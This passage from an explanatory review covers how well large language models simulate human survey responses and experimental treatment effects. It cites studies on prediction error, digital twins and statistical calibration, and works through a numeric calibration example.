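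- Toubia and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 experiments from behavioural economics. Gui and Toubia report that the simulations predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

A model can also forecast a result without simulating the participants. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) applied an automated forecasting method to 276 field experiments from economics. The method was right 78% of the time, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas could be much harder to predict.

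Li and Ji (2026) study the gap between individual answers and treatment effects in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each received the profiles of the real participants and predicted their responses on scales from 0 to 100.

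The models were off by 24 to 26 points on individual responses, compared with 23 to 24 for ordinary regressions fitted to human data. On treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so countries with more realistic simulated responses did not reliably have more accurate treatment effects.

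Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Including examples from similar people in the prompt produced the most realistic responses in all three models, but it raised the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly actions, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that made the models reason through a psychological theory gave the most accurate effects, with errors below 6 points. Yet under that prompt, the correlation between belief and action in GPT-4o mini's responses was 0.75, compared with 0.11 among the humans.

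Li and Ji's results also suggest a source of error besides confounding. When they reversed the persuasive force of a message, the simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but the simulated actions did not. The models seem to have derived behaviour partly from attitudes, although the two are only loosely connected in people.

Training on human choices can make simulated responses more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies absent from the training data, the best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human responses. Li and Ji's results show that such a gain in realism need not bring an equal gain in the accuracy of treatment effects.

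### Populations, individuals and effects

Conditioning is the right operation for predicting how a population would answer a survey. The researcher wants P(answer | description), so whatever the model correctly infers from the description improves the forecast. The model must reproduce the real mix of people who fit the description, and only a survey of those people can confirm that it does. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

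Predicting one person's answers requires information that distinguishes them from others of the same age, income and politics. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with that person's actual answers in 19 new studies. To score accuracy, they divided the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1.

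| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model's | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers achieve. The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic traits alone. They helped to rank people, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation between people.

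Simulated people can predict the effect of a change only if the unstated details stay the same in both conditions, and human experiments are needed to check the size of the effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) contrasts two strategies. Heuristic repairs, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, are meant to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones. Statistical calibration uses a human sample to correct the simulation, and under explicit assumptions it gives valid estimates even when the simulation is wrong. Horton and colleagues also want human data for firm conclusions, and recommend simulations mainly for exploring ideas and piloting experiments, where a false lead does little harm.

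A simple form of calibration is

estimated effect = simulated effect in a large group + (human effect − simulated effect) in a small randomised group

Suppose a simulation of 10,000 people gives an effect of 12 points. In a real experiment with 1,000 people, the effect is 5 points, but simulating those same people gives 11. The corrected estimate is 12 + (5 − 11) = 6 points. Confounding in the simulation cancels out on average because it affects both simulated figures alike.

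How much this improves on the human experiment alone depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), shows when several such estimators increase precision. In the best case, with ideal weighting and unlimited simulated answers, a predictor whose correlation with people's answers is r reduces the variance by a fraction r². With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, 1,000 human participants would give as much precision as about 1,040 would without the simulation, and a correlation of 0.7 would raise that to about 1,960.
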